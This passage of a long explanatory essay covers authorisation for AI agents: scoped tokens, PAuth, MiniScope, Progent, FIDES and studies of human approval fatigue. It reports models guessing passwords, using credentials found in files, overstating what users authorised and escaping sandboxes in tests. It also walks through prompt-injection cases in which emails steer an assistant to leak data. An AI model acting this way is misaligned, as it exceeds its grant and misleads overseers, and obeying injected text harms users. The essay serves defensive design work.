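The assistant can also misuse its access when no email contains an attack. It may misread a request and open a ticket to close a customer's account when she only asked whether it *could* be closed. It may send a message to `support-partners`, a channel that an outside company can read, instead of `support`. In AgentDojo's original tests, the models of 2024 completed fewer than two-thirds of the tasks even without an attack. Today's models do much better, but they can make an ordinary mistake on any of the 40 messages a day, so the *n* in the formula grows much faster than it does for attacks.

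Narrow grants limit a model's mistakes as well as attacks. A webhook for one channel can't post in another, whichever channel the model chooses. But narrow grants don't prevent the model from sending the wrong content to the correct destination.

A model may also use credentials that weren't provided for the task. Suppose the tracker rejects a call with a 403 error, and a customer's attached log file contains an administrator's key. To finish the task, the model might try the key if it has a tool that can send a request with it. The assistant's own scopes wouldn't prevent this, because the key has its own permissions.

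Anthropic saw an early version of Opus 5 guess passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions), the company also found the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and in each one the model was trying to complete the user's task.

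Tests that tempt the model produce much higher rates. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach) and measured how often they used credentials or files from outside it. In the November 2026 results, covered in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the older Mythos 5 in 39 per cent. Merely reaching outside the sandbox is more common. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models did so in a fifth to a third of such scenarios, and that simple measures, such as telling the model where the sandbox's limits lie, cut this by up to 96 per cent.

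### Whether better training is enough

The hopeful view is that all of these rates will keep falling. In the sandbox tests, the rate fell from 39 to 3.1 per cent in less than a year. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses faster than people can, so that it can fix them before release. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

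Opus 5 achieved that zero only with auto mode on. Without it, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Training reduced the attack success rate from 31.5 per cent for the previous model to 3.7 per cent, and software outside the model reduced it to zero. The same article notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Progress hasn't been steady either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by outside researchers, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable regressions. Anthropic also discovered that some of Mythos 5.1's training environments had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that the model had started doing this in other environments too. Anthropic has removed the faulty environments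 from later training.

The deeper objection would apply even if models had lower failure rates. A scope check refuses every forbidden call under the same rule, however the request is worded. A model's failure rate only describes how it did against a particular set of attacks. Opus 5's rate rose from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent against a stronger attacker, so a figure like this can't be used to determine what a model should be permitted to do.

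Conventional controls also fail. All 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one authorization flaw. But a developer who finds a missing PKCE check can add it and then test that the server refuses every request without PKCE. Nobody can yet correct a model and verify in the same way how it will respond to an email it hasn't seen.

It seems right to treat training as a way to make incidents rarer, and to rely on permissions where even one incident would be too many. If the support assistant can't send mail, a stranger's email can't make it forward the mailbox, however persuasive it is. The customer's card number is harder to protect because no scope keeps it out of the channel. Unless something else inspects the post, the only safeguard is the model's judgement.

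## Limiting a grant to a single task

A stranger's email, a model's mistake or a stolen token could do much less harm if the support assistant had permission only for what each job requires. OAuth scopes can't set that limit, because a scope permits a type of action and a job consists of particular operations. An operation is an action with its details filled in, such as opening a ticket with a specific title in a specific project.

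Narrower scopes only partly limit a grant to a single task. If a bank offered a scope for transfers of up to $500, a tool could use it to send $499 when the user had agreed to only $100. Sharma and colleagues argue that adding more scopes can't solve this. The combinations of recipient, amount and date multiply quickly, and some values don't exist when the user gives permission. For example, the amount in "Pay a quarter of my card balance" isn't known until the card company reports the balance.

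The software around the model often has the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build such assistants, and found that by default they control which tools a model can call but don't authorize the values in each call.

### Tokens tied to one rule

IFTTT ("If This Then That") had this problem years before language models could use tools. It lets people link their accounts with rules such as "if I post a picture to Instagram, save it to Dropbox", and it holds OAuth tokens for the accounts that each rule links.

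Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled-IFTTT*, measured how much more access IFTTT's OAuth tokens gave it than it needed. They couldn't see those tokens, so they obtained equivalent ones for test accounts. They called each service's documented functions once with a valid token and once with a deliberately broken one, to distinguish permission errors from other failures. Of the 24 services they examined, 18 gave IFTTT access to functions that none of its features used, with an average of 26 such functions each. The Google Drive token could delete files, for example, although IFTTT offered no rule that deleted anything.

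The 24 services were eight of the most popular ones that the researchers could measure, plus all 16 measurable services for physical devices. Because they were not a random sample of IFTTT's 297 services, the proportion across the whole platform could differ from three-quarters. Of the 128 consent screens that the researchers recorded, 122 only let the user accept or decline everything.

Removing the unused functions would still have left a token that could send any email to anyone. Fernandes and colleagues therefore designed a token that works for only one rule. Suppose a user wants IFTTT to email each new item on a shopping list to a partner:

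1. The user connects both services through an app on their phone. The app receives a "transfer token", whose only use is to obtain narrower tokens, and never sends it to IFTTT's servers.
2. When the user creates the rule, the app obtains one token for watching the list and another for sending this kind of email to this address. IFTTT's servers receive only these two.
3. When someone adds an item, the shopping-list service signs a short record of the event, with the time and an expiry.
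4. The email service checks the signature and the time, and confirms that the event, the function and its parameters match the rule. Only then does it send the email.

An attacker who broke into IFTTT could not use these tokens to send an email unless someone had actually added an item, and could not change the text or the recipient. The checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each run. *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2018), by the same team, briefly surveys seven such platforms and presents this approach as a general principle for them.

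The design doesn't stop a thief from reading the data that passes through the platform, and every connected service has to add support for the new tokens. It also relies on IFTTT users choosing the whole action from a menu in advance, but the support assistant's model writes each ticket's title itself after reading the mail.

### Structured requests

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets a client describe the access it wants in a structured form. For the customer who can't log in, the assistant might send the tracker's authorization server this:

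```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "ticket",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "project": "SUPPORT",
    "title": "Login fails after update"
  }
]
```

Each service defines its own types and fields, and the ones here are invented. The consent screen could show the manager the project and title, and the tracker could then reject any other ticket. Even without the title, the request would limit the assistant to one project, which Jira's scopes can't do.

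But the client must supply every value when it asks for permission. The assistant doesn't know tonight's ticket titles, so the manager must either allow any title or approve each ticket as it comes up. Sharma and colleagues point out that for a job with several steps, this amounts to confirming every call.

The request also doesn't describe the job that the ticket belongs to. IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft extension, notes that such an entry states some authority but not the task it serves, and has no lifecycle of its own. The draft proposes a separate record of the approved task, so that an authorization server can stop issuing tokens once someone withdraws the task. The proposed extension doesn't check individual actions, and the draft calls for another layer of enforcement where an agent's actions have serious consequences.

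### How PAuth checks a call against the task

Sharma and colleagues propose to make the task itself the permission. Their system, PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), has each service work out from the user's words which calls it should expect. In their bank example, a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account:

1. The user checks the wording of the task and signs it, so the agent can't change it. Citi and Chase both receive the signed text.
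2. At each company, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees only the task and the list of available tools, so a malicious email or web page can't reach it. If it fails to produce a valid program after two more attempts, the task authorizes nothing at that company.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the company's own calls. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice. Chase's slice is `Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4)`.
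4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an "envelope", which holds the value and a description of how Citi produced it, signed with Citi's private key.
5. The agent asks Chase to make the payment and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4 and compares the result with the amount in the call.

| Call to Chase, with Citi's signed balance of $400 | Result |
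|---|---|
| Pay $100 to the Citi card | Chase pays |
| Pay $101 to the Citi card | Chase refuses and asks the user |
| Pay $100 to any other account | Chase refuses and asks the user |

Chase would have accepted all three calls with an ordinary transfer token. PAuth rejects a wrong call whether it comes from malware, an injected instruction or a simple mistake, because the call doesn't match the slice.

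The user loses some privacy because every company involved reads the whole task, including the parts that concern the others. Chase, for example, learns the user's Citi balance. Sharma and colleagues accept this because a company can't check whether an agent is following a task without knowing the task.

### How far the test results reach

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench from the simulated accounts in AgentDojo and added a set of shopping tasks. AuthBench contains 100 ordinary tasks and 634 calls that a compromised agent might make, such as paying the wrong person, using a tool the task doesn't need or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. Forty-four of the tasks involve at least three calls, so users would have had to answer many more questions if they had confirmed each call by hand.

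PAuth's perfect score on ordinary tasks depends on their wording. With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth accepted 71 of the 100 tasks without a question. The other 29 left out a value or referred to a file or message that contained it. One asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", using details from a message. The reworded version gives her name and email address and lists the two channels, so someone had worked out whom to invite and where before PAuth checked the task.

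Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent can do this rewording itself. It would read the message, add the address to the task text, highlight it, and ask the user to confirm and sign the new version. This is convenient, but it makes prompt injection possible again, because a malicious message could supply a false address and PAuth would then enforce a task that sends the payment or invitation there. The only remaining protection would be the user reading the highlighted text carefully, which the paper lists among its assumptions.

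In these results, a "blocked" call is one that the service asks the user to approve. All 634 calls would have triggered a prompt, and a user who clicked "yes" would have let the call through. PAuth's prompts at least show the amount and the recipient. During an overnight run, nobody is there to answer, so the call would have to wait.

Only the translation step of the checking depends on a language model. Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct. Even so, the true failure rate for tasks like these could be as high as about 3 per cent, and Sharma and colleagues describe the tasks as favourable. They expect most translation errors to cause needless questions, because a wrong slice would rarely match an attacker's call.

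That argument is convincing for attacks but weaker for misunderstandings. The agent and the service both use language models to interpret the same sentence, so they may misread it in the same way, and then the call and the slice will match. One AuthBench task asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank's slice picks the first incoming payment of exactly $10 among the last ten transactions. If somebody else had also sent $10 recently, the refund could go to the wrong person and PAuth would allow it. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguous language as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm.

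Adoption may be the hardest assumption to meet. Chase can check the payment only if it runs PAuth and Citi signs its balances. The language model's cost isn't much of an obstacle, averaging between $0.002 and $0.038 per task. A company could put a trusted proxy in front of a service that hasn't adopted PAuth. The proxy would hold the OAuth tokens and make the checks, so an intruder who controlled it could bypass them.

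### Choosing among the scopes that exist

A less ambitious approach is to keep today's scopes and give the assistant only the ones that its current task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this with ordinary software placed between the agent and its connected services. The agent first submits a plan, which is a list of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes permit each call in the services' public documentation and solves a small optimization problem:

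```
choose the set of scopes with the lowest total cost
such that every planned call has at least one chosen scope that permits it
```

MiniScope weights each scope by the number of functions it permits. It then asks the user to approve any new scopes once, for the session or permanently. It keeps the real OAuth tokens away from the agent and blocks calls outside the approved scopes. If instructions in an email lead the agent to try to delete messages during a task that only required reading them, the new plan needs another scope, so MiniScope asks the user to approve it.

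Finding the smallest set of scopes is difficult. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions can each be authorized by more than one scope. Zhu and colleagues wrote synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Outlook, and compared MiniScope's results with those of language models. The 2025 commercial models chose the smallest set in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and open models did so in 20 to 34 per cent. When commercial models erred, they usually selected more access than the task needed.

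Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, and found six that requested more access than their advertised features needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had access to 50 functions but needed only 32, and the extra access let it change and delete mail. These connectors may have changed since December 2025.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't check the values in a call. They suggest that a later version could limit a permission to post in Slack to one channel by reading the recipient in the agent's plan, though users would have to answer more questions.

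A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions for each function. A program could read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either of two scopes. One covers 286 functions and can change data, while the other covers 565 but is Google's read-only option. By MiniScope's count, the first is smaller, but many administrators would choose the second.

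Xu generated tasks from the structure of the tables and found that about 30 per cent of those for Microsoft Graph had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2 per cent of those for Google. These figures describe the tables, so real tasks may have this problem more or less often. They still suggest that some of the "errors" in a test like Zhu and colleagues' are differences of opinion about risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

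### Matching permissions to a task's meaning

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan, so it can't check whether that plan matches the user's request. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) assigns that check to the authorization server. A trusted proxy records the user's request before the agent receives it. When the agent asks for permission to use a tool, a language model at the authorization server compares the recorded request with the tool's description to determine whether the task requires that tool.

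No suitable test data existed, so El Helou and colleagues built a dataset called ASTRA. They collected 352 tools from 12 MCP servers and had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of these tools but didn't name them. They then mixed correct permission requests with wrong ones, most of which came from the same server as the right tool.

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved | Approved tools that were needed |
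|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 81% |

The errors accumulate because refusing any one needed tool can stop a task. For the three-tool tasks as a whole, the rate of wrongful refusals reached 78 per cent. An assistant that lacked necessary permissions this often would be useless, and its owner would probably turn the matcher off. Roughly one in five approvals was also for a tool the task didn't need, though that share depends on how many wrong requests the researchers put into the test.

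GPT-4o also made the decisions, and newer models would almost certainly do better. But their results may still depend on how a task is worded. On Toucan, an existing public dataset, the matcher approved 86 per cent of the needed tools even in three-tool tasks. El Helou and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, since many Toucan tasks read like lists of actions. Wording also mattered in PAuth's test, where 71 tasks were accepted as first worded and 100 after rewriting.

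Later systems combine matching with firmer limits. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), CAPMAS selects scopes by meaning and then issues tokens that a holder can narrow further before passing them on. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan sets a fixed limit on the permissions the matcher can grant each job role and forbids certain combinations of permissions. With such a limit, a matcher's mistake can't give the support assistant administrator rights, and a ban on combinations could address the data paths created when one tool can both read mail and post to chat.

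### When the task depends on text that hasn't arrived

All these methods work best when the user can describe the job fully before it starts. The support assistant has a standing instruction to open a ticket and post a summary for each new customer email. PAuth can't turn this into exact expectations. Its restricted programs have no open-ended loops, so the number of emails would have to be known in advance. Where a value depends on a language model's reading of some text, PAuth inserts a placeholder that no actual value can match. Every ticket title and every summary would therefore lead to a question for the manager, which means 80 questions a day if 40 emails arrive.

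One way around this is to treat each email as a new task. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* treats scheduled and event-driven work this way, and recommends that each run receive only the access it needs for as long as it needs it. OpenFGA is a system for storing and checking permissions, and its documentation on *task based authorization* shows how a service could record these limits. The task becomes an entity with its own permissions, for example on one project or one ticket. The service then checks that both the user and the task have access.

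A grant for one task could let the support assistant read one email, create one ticket in `SUPPORT` and post once in one channel. Over a day, such grants would allow only the 80 pairings of a message with a destination that the work needs. Gmail's scopes can't limit access to one message, so a connector or proxy that the assistant doesn't control would have to enforce the limit.

The signed events that Fernandes and colleagues designed could make this stricter. If the tracker required a signed record of a new email before accepting a ticket, a thief with the assistant's token couldn't create tickets at will. This goes beyond what they tested, because their check also required the action's content to follow from the event by a fixed rule. The tracker could verify a title copied from the email's subject line, which doesn't take a model, but not a title that a model had written.

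"Deal with my inbox" is harder still, because the instruction doesn't specify the types of action. One email may need a reply, another a calendar entry and a third an invoice payment. The tool should pay only if the invoice is genuine, and a fraudster can write one that looks right. Permission for everything an inbox might require would be close to the broad grant the user wanted to avoid.

The user can still set outer limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating plain-language instructions into structured permissions that people can review and software can enforce. It distinguishes limits on the actions an agent may take from limits on the resources it may use. The user might let an inbox assistant sort mail and draft replies, but allow it to send messages or make payments only for tasks the user approves one at a time. This would make the assistant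 less useful, but a malicious email could no longer make it pay anyone without that approval.

New resources can appear during a task as well. When the assistant creates a ticket, the tracker returns a ticket number that didn't exist when the manager gave permission, and the customer's next email may ask for a change to that ticket. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) separates permission for the task from the decision whether the agent may use something that an authorized call has just returned. A simple rule would let the assistant edit tickets it created. A shared folder that a customer links to in an email needs more caution, because the customer chose what is in it.

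## Checking each action while the tool runs

If a customer's email links to a shared folder, software has to decide during the run whether the assistant may open it. This check belongs between the model, which proposes the tool call, and the connector, which sends it. Software at this point, which security engineers call a policy enforcement point, compares the proposed call with a set of rules, then sends it on, refuses it or asks a person. The model cannot change those rules, even if instructions injected through an email change what it proposes.

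The check works only if every call passes through it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to install its check. A developer can build it into the application, or a user can run it as a proxy between the application and its MCP servers. The proxy needs no changes to the application, but it misses calls to the application's built-in tools. In the ShadowLeak attack, the agent leaked data through its own browsing tool, which a proxy in front of the mail server would not have covered. The proxy should also hold the OAuth tokens, so that the application can't call the tracker directly.

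### Rules about calls

A rule in Progent names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on each value in the call. In slightly simplified notation, the support assistant's rule for chat would be:

`allow post_message when { channel == "support" }`

Progent applies "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It therefore blocks posts to `support-partners` and calls to any tool without a rule. By default, the model receives an error message that gives the reason, so it can look for another way to finish the job.

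The same rule permits this call:

`post_message(channel="support", text="Login fails. Card: 4111 1111 1111 1111")`

The rule restricts the channel but not the text. Progent can also match patterns, so an administrator could forbid any text with 16 digits in a row. That pattern would not match this number, which contains spaces, and a pattern that allowed for spaces would still miss a number that the model spelled out in words.

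Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, expresses the same limit in terms of who acts, what they do and what they do it to:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-assistant",
  action == Action::"postMessage",
  resource == Channel::"support"
);
```

Cedar also denies requests by default and lets a "forbid" rule override a "permit" rule. Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages don't suit AI agents, whose needs change during a task. Their objection hardly matters for the support assistant, because its channel never changes, but it matters more when the task itself arrives in an email.

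In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent. The first rules allow only a search for Alice's email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to Slack, so the agent needs more tools. A language model proposes new rules, and a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) tests whether they permit anything new:

`calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules`

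Progent applies the new rules at once if its solver confirms that they don't expand the agent's permissions. Otherwise it requires approval. An injected instruction might lead the model to propose a rule that allows mailing the inbox to an attacker, but the solver would classify that rule as an expansion.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents still completed about as many tasks. But Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these figures measure how well the rule-writing model resisted the attacks. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and only 6 per cent of updates were expansions. However, the researchers generously assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness.

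An administrator can write the rules by hand to avoid the model's mistakes, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that writing them by hand is also error-prone.

### Following the data

Sometimes a tool call satisfies every rule and still does what the user prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

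Information-flow control keeps that history. It labels data, keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data, and checks them before each call. CaMeL, a 2025 design, first turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python. An email can supply values to this program but can't add steps to it. CaMeL also checks where the values came from before each call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that in a sandbox that permits outgoing mail, by contrast, an injected prompt can still send secrets in a plausible message. It also warns that features CaMeL inherits from Python make it hard to give strong guarantees about data flows. Shi and colleagues add that developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL, and that the agent becomes less useful as a result.

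FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted. The other lists who may read it. A text made from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result:

`{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dan} = {Ben, Chloe}`

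FIDES can then enforce two rules. Untrusted data must not influence the choice of a consequential action, and each piece of data may go only to people on its list of readers.

Suppose a customer's email reports a login fault and also contains an instruction to copy the message to `support-partners`, the channel that an outside company can read. The support assistant's run would go like this:

1. The mail connector returns the email. FIDES labels the text untrusted, lists the customer and the support team as readers, and stores it in a variable. The model that plans the run receives only the name `#mail_1`.
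2. The planning model has a second model, which has no tools, summarise `#mail_1`. FIDES stores the result as `#summary_1` with the same labels. The injected instruction can distort the summary but can't trigger a call.
3. The planning model proposes to post `#summary_1` in `support`. The manager's instructions determined the tool and the channel, and everyone in the channel may read the mail, so FIDES allows the call.
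4. If the planning model instead opens `#mail_1` to read it directly, its later choices count as untrusted. Should it now propose to post the email in `support-partners`, FIDES stops the call on both grounds: untrusted text influenced the choice, and the partner company isn't on the list of readers.

If the policy treats posting as consequential, the planning model also couldn't post in `support` after opening the email. FIDES can avoid this by having the second model answer a fixed question, such as whether the email reports a fault, with a yes or a no. A single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so the policy can let the run continue, though an attacker could still cause the model to give the wrong answer.

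A customer's card number would still reach the `support` channel, because everyone there is allowed to read the email it came from. To prevent this, software would first have to recognise the card number, and somebody would have to give it its own, shorter list of permitted readers.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are for tasks without an attack.

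| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros are partly due to the test setup. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. The result does show that the checks work when the labels are correct.

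Average completion across the four settings fell from 84 to 50 per cent. It fell by about 24 of those 34 points even with the checks switched off, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Better models should recover much of that loss, and OpenAI's o1 raised the travel score from 41 to 68 per cent. Some of the remaining loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid.

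*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more encouraging result from applying the same approach to the command line, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. Flowsh runs each command in isolation and records which files and sites the command reads. It applies file changes only after checking them, and it blocks forbidden network requests. None of the attacks in the 19 test cases succeeded, even when the attacker had full control of the model's output after the injection. This makes the result more robust than a model's own resistance rate, which can fall sharply against a better attacker.

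Labels also tend to pile up. If the assistant handles 40 emails in one context, its last summary carries the restrictions of all 40. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and reduces it by estimating which inputs actually went into an output. In its tests, none of 34 attack calls got past a rule against untrusted data. But the estimate can be wrong, and dropping a label that mattered could let through a call that should be blocked. The support assistant could avoid most of the problem by starting a new context for each email.

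### Resources that appear during a run

Suppose the manager lets the assistant create a test account in the company's product to reproduce a customer's problem. The call is permitted, and a check on the request would find nothing wrong, but the product returns an account with administrator rights.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* proposes a second decision, about what came back:

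1. Quarantine: the new account's credentials go into a vault that the agent can't open.
2. Resolve: software asks the provider what the account can actually do.
3. Activate: if those powers fit the task's limits, the agent receives a reference to the account, never the password. Each later use goes through another check.

The limits apply to everything the agent has acquired, taken together. A policy might let it hold a credential that reads private data or one that publishes, but not both. Spending limits can't enforce such a rule, because an agent could sign up for free accounts under different names, and a refund returns the money without deleting the credential.

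In tests, the reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases with real software containers, the two harmless ones ran to completion and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization. The designers chose these cases, so the tests mainly confirm that the system follows its specification.

Adoption depends on the providers, because the design does not activate a resource if it can't establish what the resource can do. The same paper audited 32 units of documentation from five sources and found that none of them alone supplied all the necessary information. A returned document is a simpler case, because the assistant can treat its text as untrusted, like an email.

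### Combining the organisation's rules with the user's delegation

The manager and the employer may want different limits. The manager can open the salary folder, and might hand the assistant everything the manager can read. The employer may want support tools to stay within support material. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, require both to agree. An agent may open a folder only if:

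`(a user who may open the folder has delegated to the agent) AND (the agent's current session lies within the folder's organisational scope)`

"Scope" here means a part of the organisation, such as a project or department, not an OAuth scope. The manager's delegation meets the first condition for the salary folder, but a session in the support scope fails the second. A folder in the support scope also stays closed if the manager has no right to open it.

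Delegations can carry conditions. In Ibrahim and Li's example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering scope. The agent can open an engineering folder that Bob is allowed to view. When the hour ends, or someone removes the session from that scope, the next check fails. An OAuth token, by contrast, keeps the content it had when the server issued it. A delegation can also cover only some resources, limit how many times agents may pass it on, or require several people to approve it.

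A company can add these conditions without rewriting its existing rules or changing employees' own access. Ibrahim and Li support this with proofs and an implementation in OpenFGA. The framework controls which resources an agent may use, but it can't detect whether a customer's email prompted the request. The support assistant would still need a check on data flows to keep a support document from reaching the wrong channel.

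### When the check asks a person

Progent and Flowsh both leave some calls to a person, so their security depends partly on how often that person makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of about 93 per cent. These high approval rates aren't proof of carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the assistant presents, which is more informative because it shows that they do object to some kinds of request.

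Anthropic also ran a direct test in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

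Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison. The testers weren't risking their own code, and people would presumably take more care with their own files, but it is hard to believe that this alone would make 13.6 per cent a dependable safeguard. The model is not a fixed rule either, and it let 11 per cent of the commands through. After improvements, it still missed 7 per cent of the synthetic attacks prepared by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

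Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. There are signs of it outside the laboratory in *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on individual lines fell by 22 per cent from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

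Some users stop reviewing actions and approve everything automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched to automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, warns vendors against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

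Better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny proposed actions, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
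| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, although they knew that judging actions was the exercise's sole purpose.

The support assistant makes roughly 120 calls a day if each of 40 emails leads to a read, a ticket and a post. At 33 seconds each, approving all of them would take the manager 66 minutes, perhaps longer than doing the job by hand. If the assistant asked for approval only for irreversible or outward-facing actions, such as closing an account or writing to a customer, and three came up in a day, the manager would spend less than two minutes on them.

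Prompting the manager less often could also stop more harmful calls. If Anthropic's rates applied here, the manager would stop about 17 per cent of the harmful calls they were asked about when prompts were few, and 5 per cent when prompts were many. Selective prompting would then stop more harmful calls overall as long as at least three in ten of them triggered a prompt.

The nearest direct comparison doesn't support this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. A second group was asked about ten actions chosen by a model and blocked 53.9 per cent. A third group first set their own rules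 for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only 39.6 per cent.

The third group chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about, against 40 per cent in the group that decided on every action, so fewer prompts didn't make them stricter. Still, 18 actions are too few to tire anyone, and some of the excess actions were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, so people may have wanted them. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group alone, which weakens the comparison.

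For an assistant that runs all day, asking about only some actions still looks better, mainly because nobody will read 120 prompts carefully. But the manager's answer shouldn't be the only protection against serious harm. If the assistant never needs to delete a customer's account, a rule should block that call outright.

### What strict rules cost

The main objection to strict rules is that they require people to list every step in advance, and people use a language model because they can't do that. If an email contains an unexpected but reasonable request, a fixed rule blocks it along with the attacks.

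The measured losses vary widely.

| System | Test | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34 points lower |
| Strict delegation rules | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6 points lower |
| Flowsh | 17 office-style tasks | 7.9 points lower |
| Flowsh | Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | 9.7 points lower |

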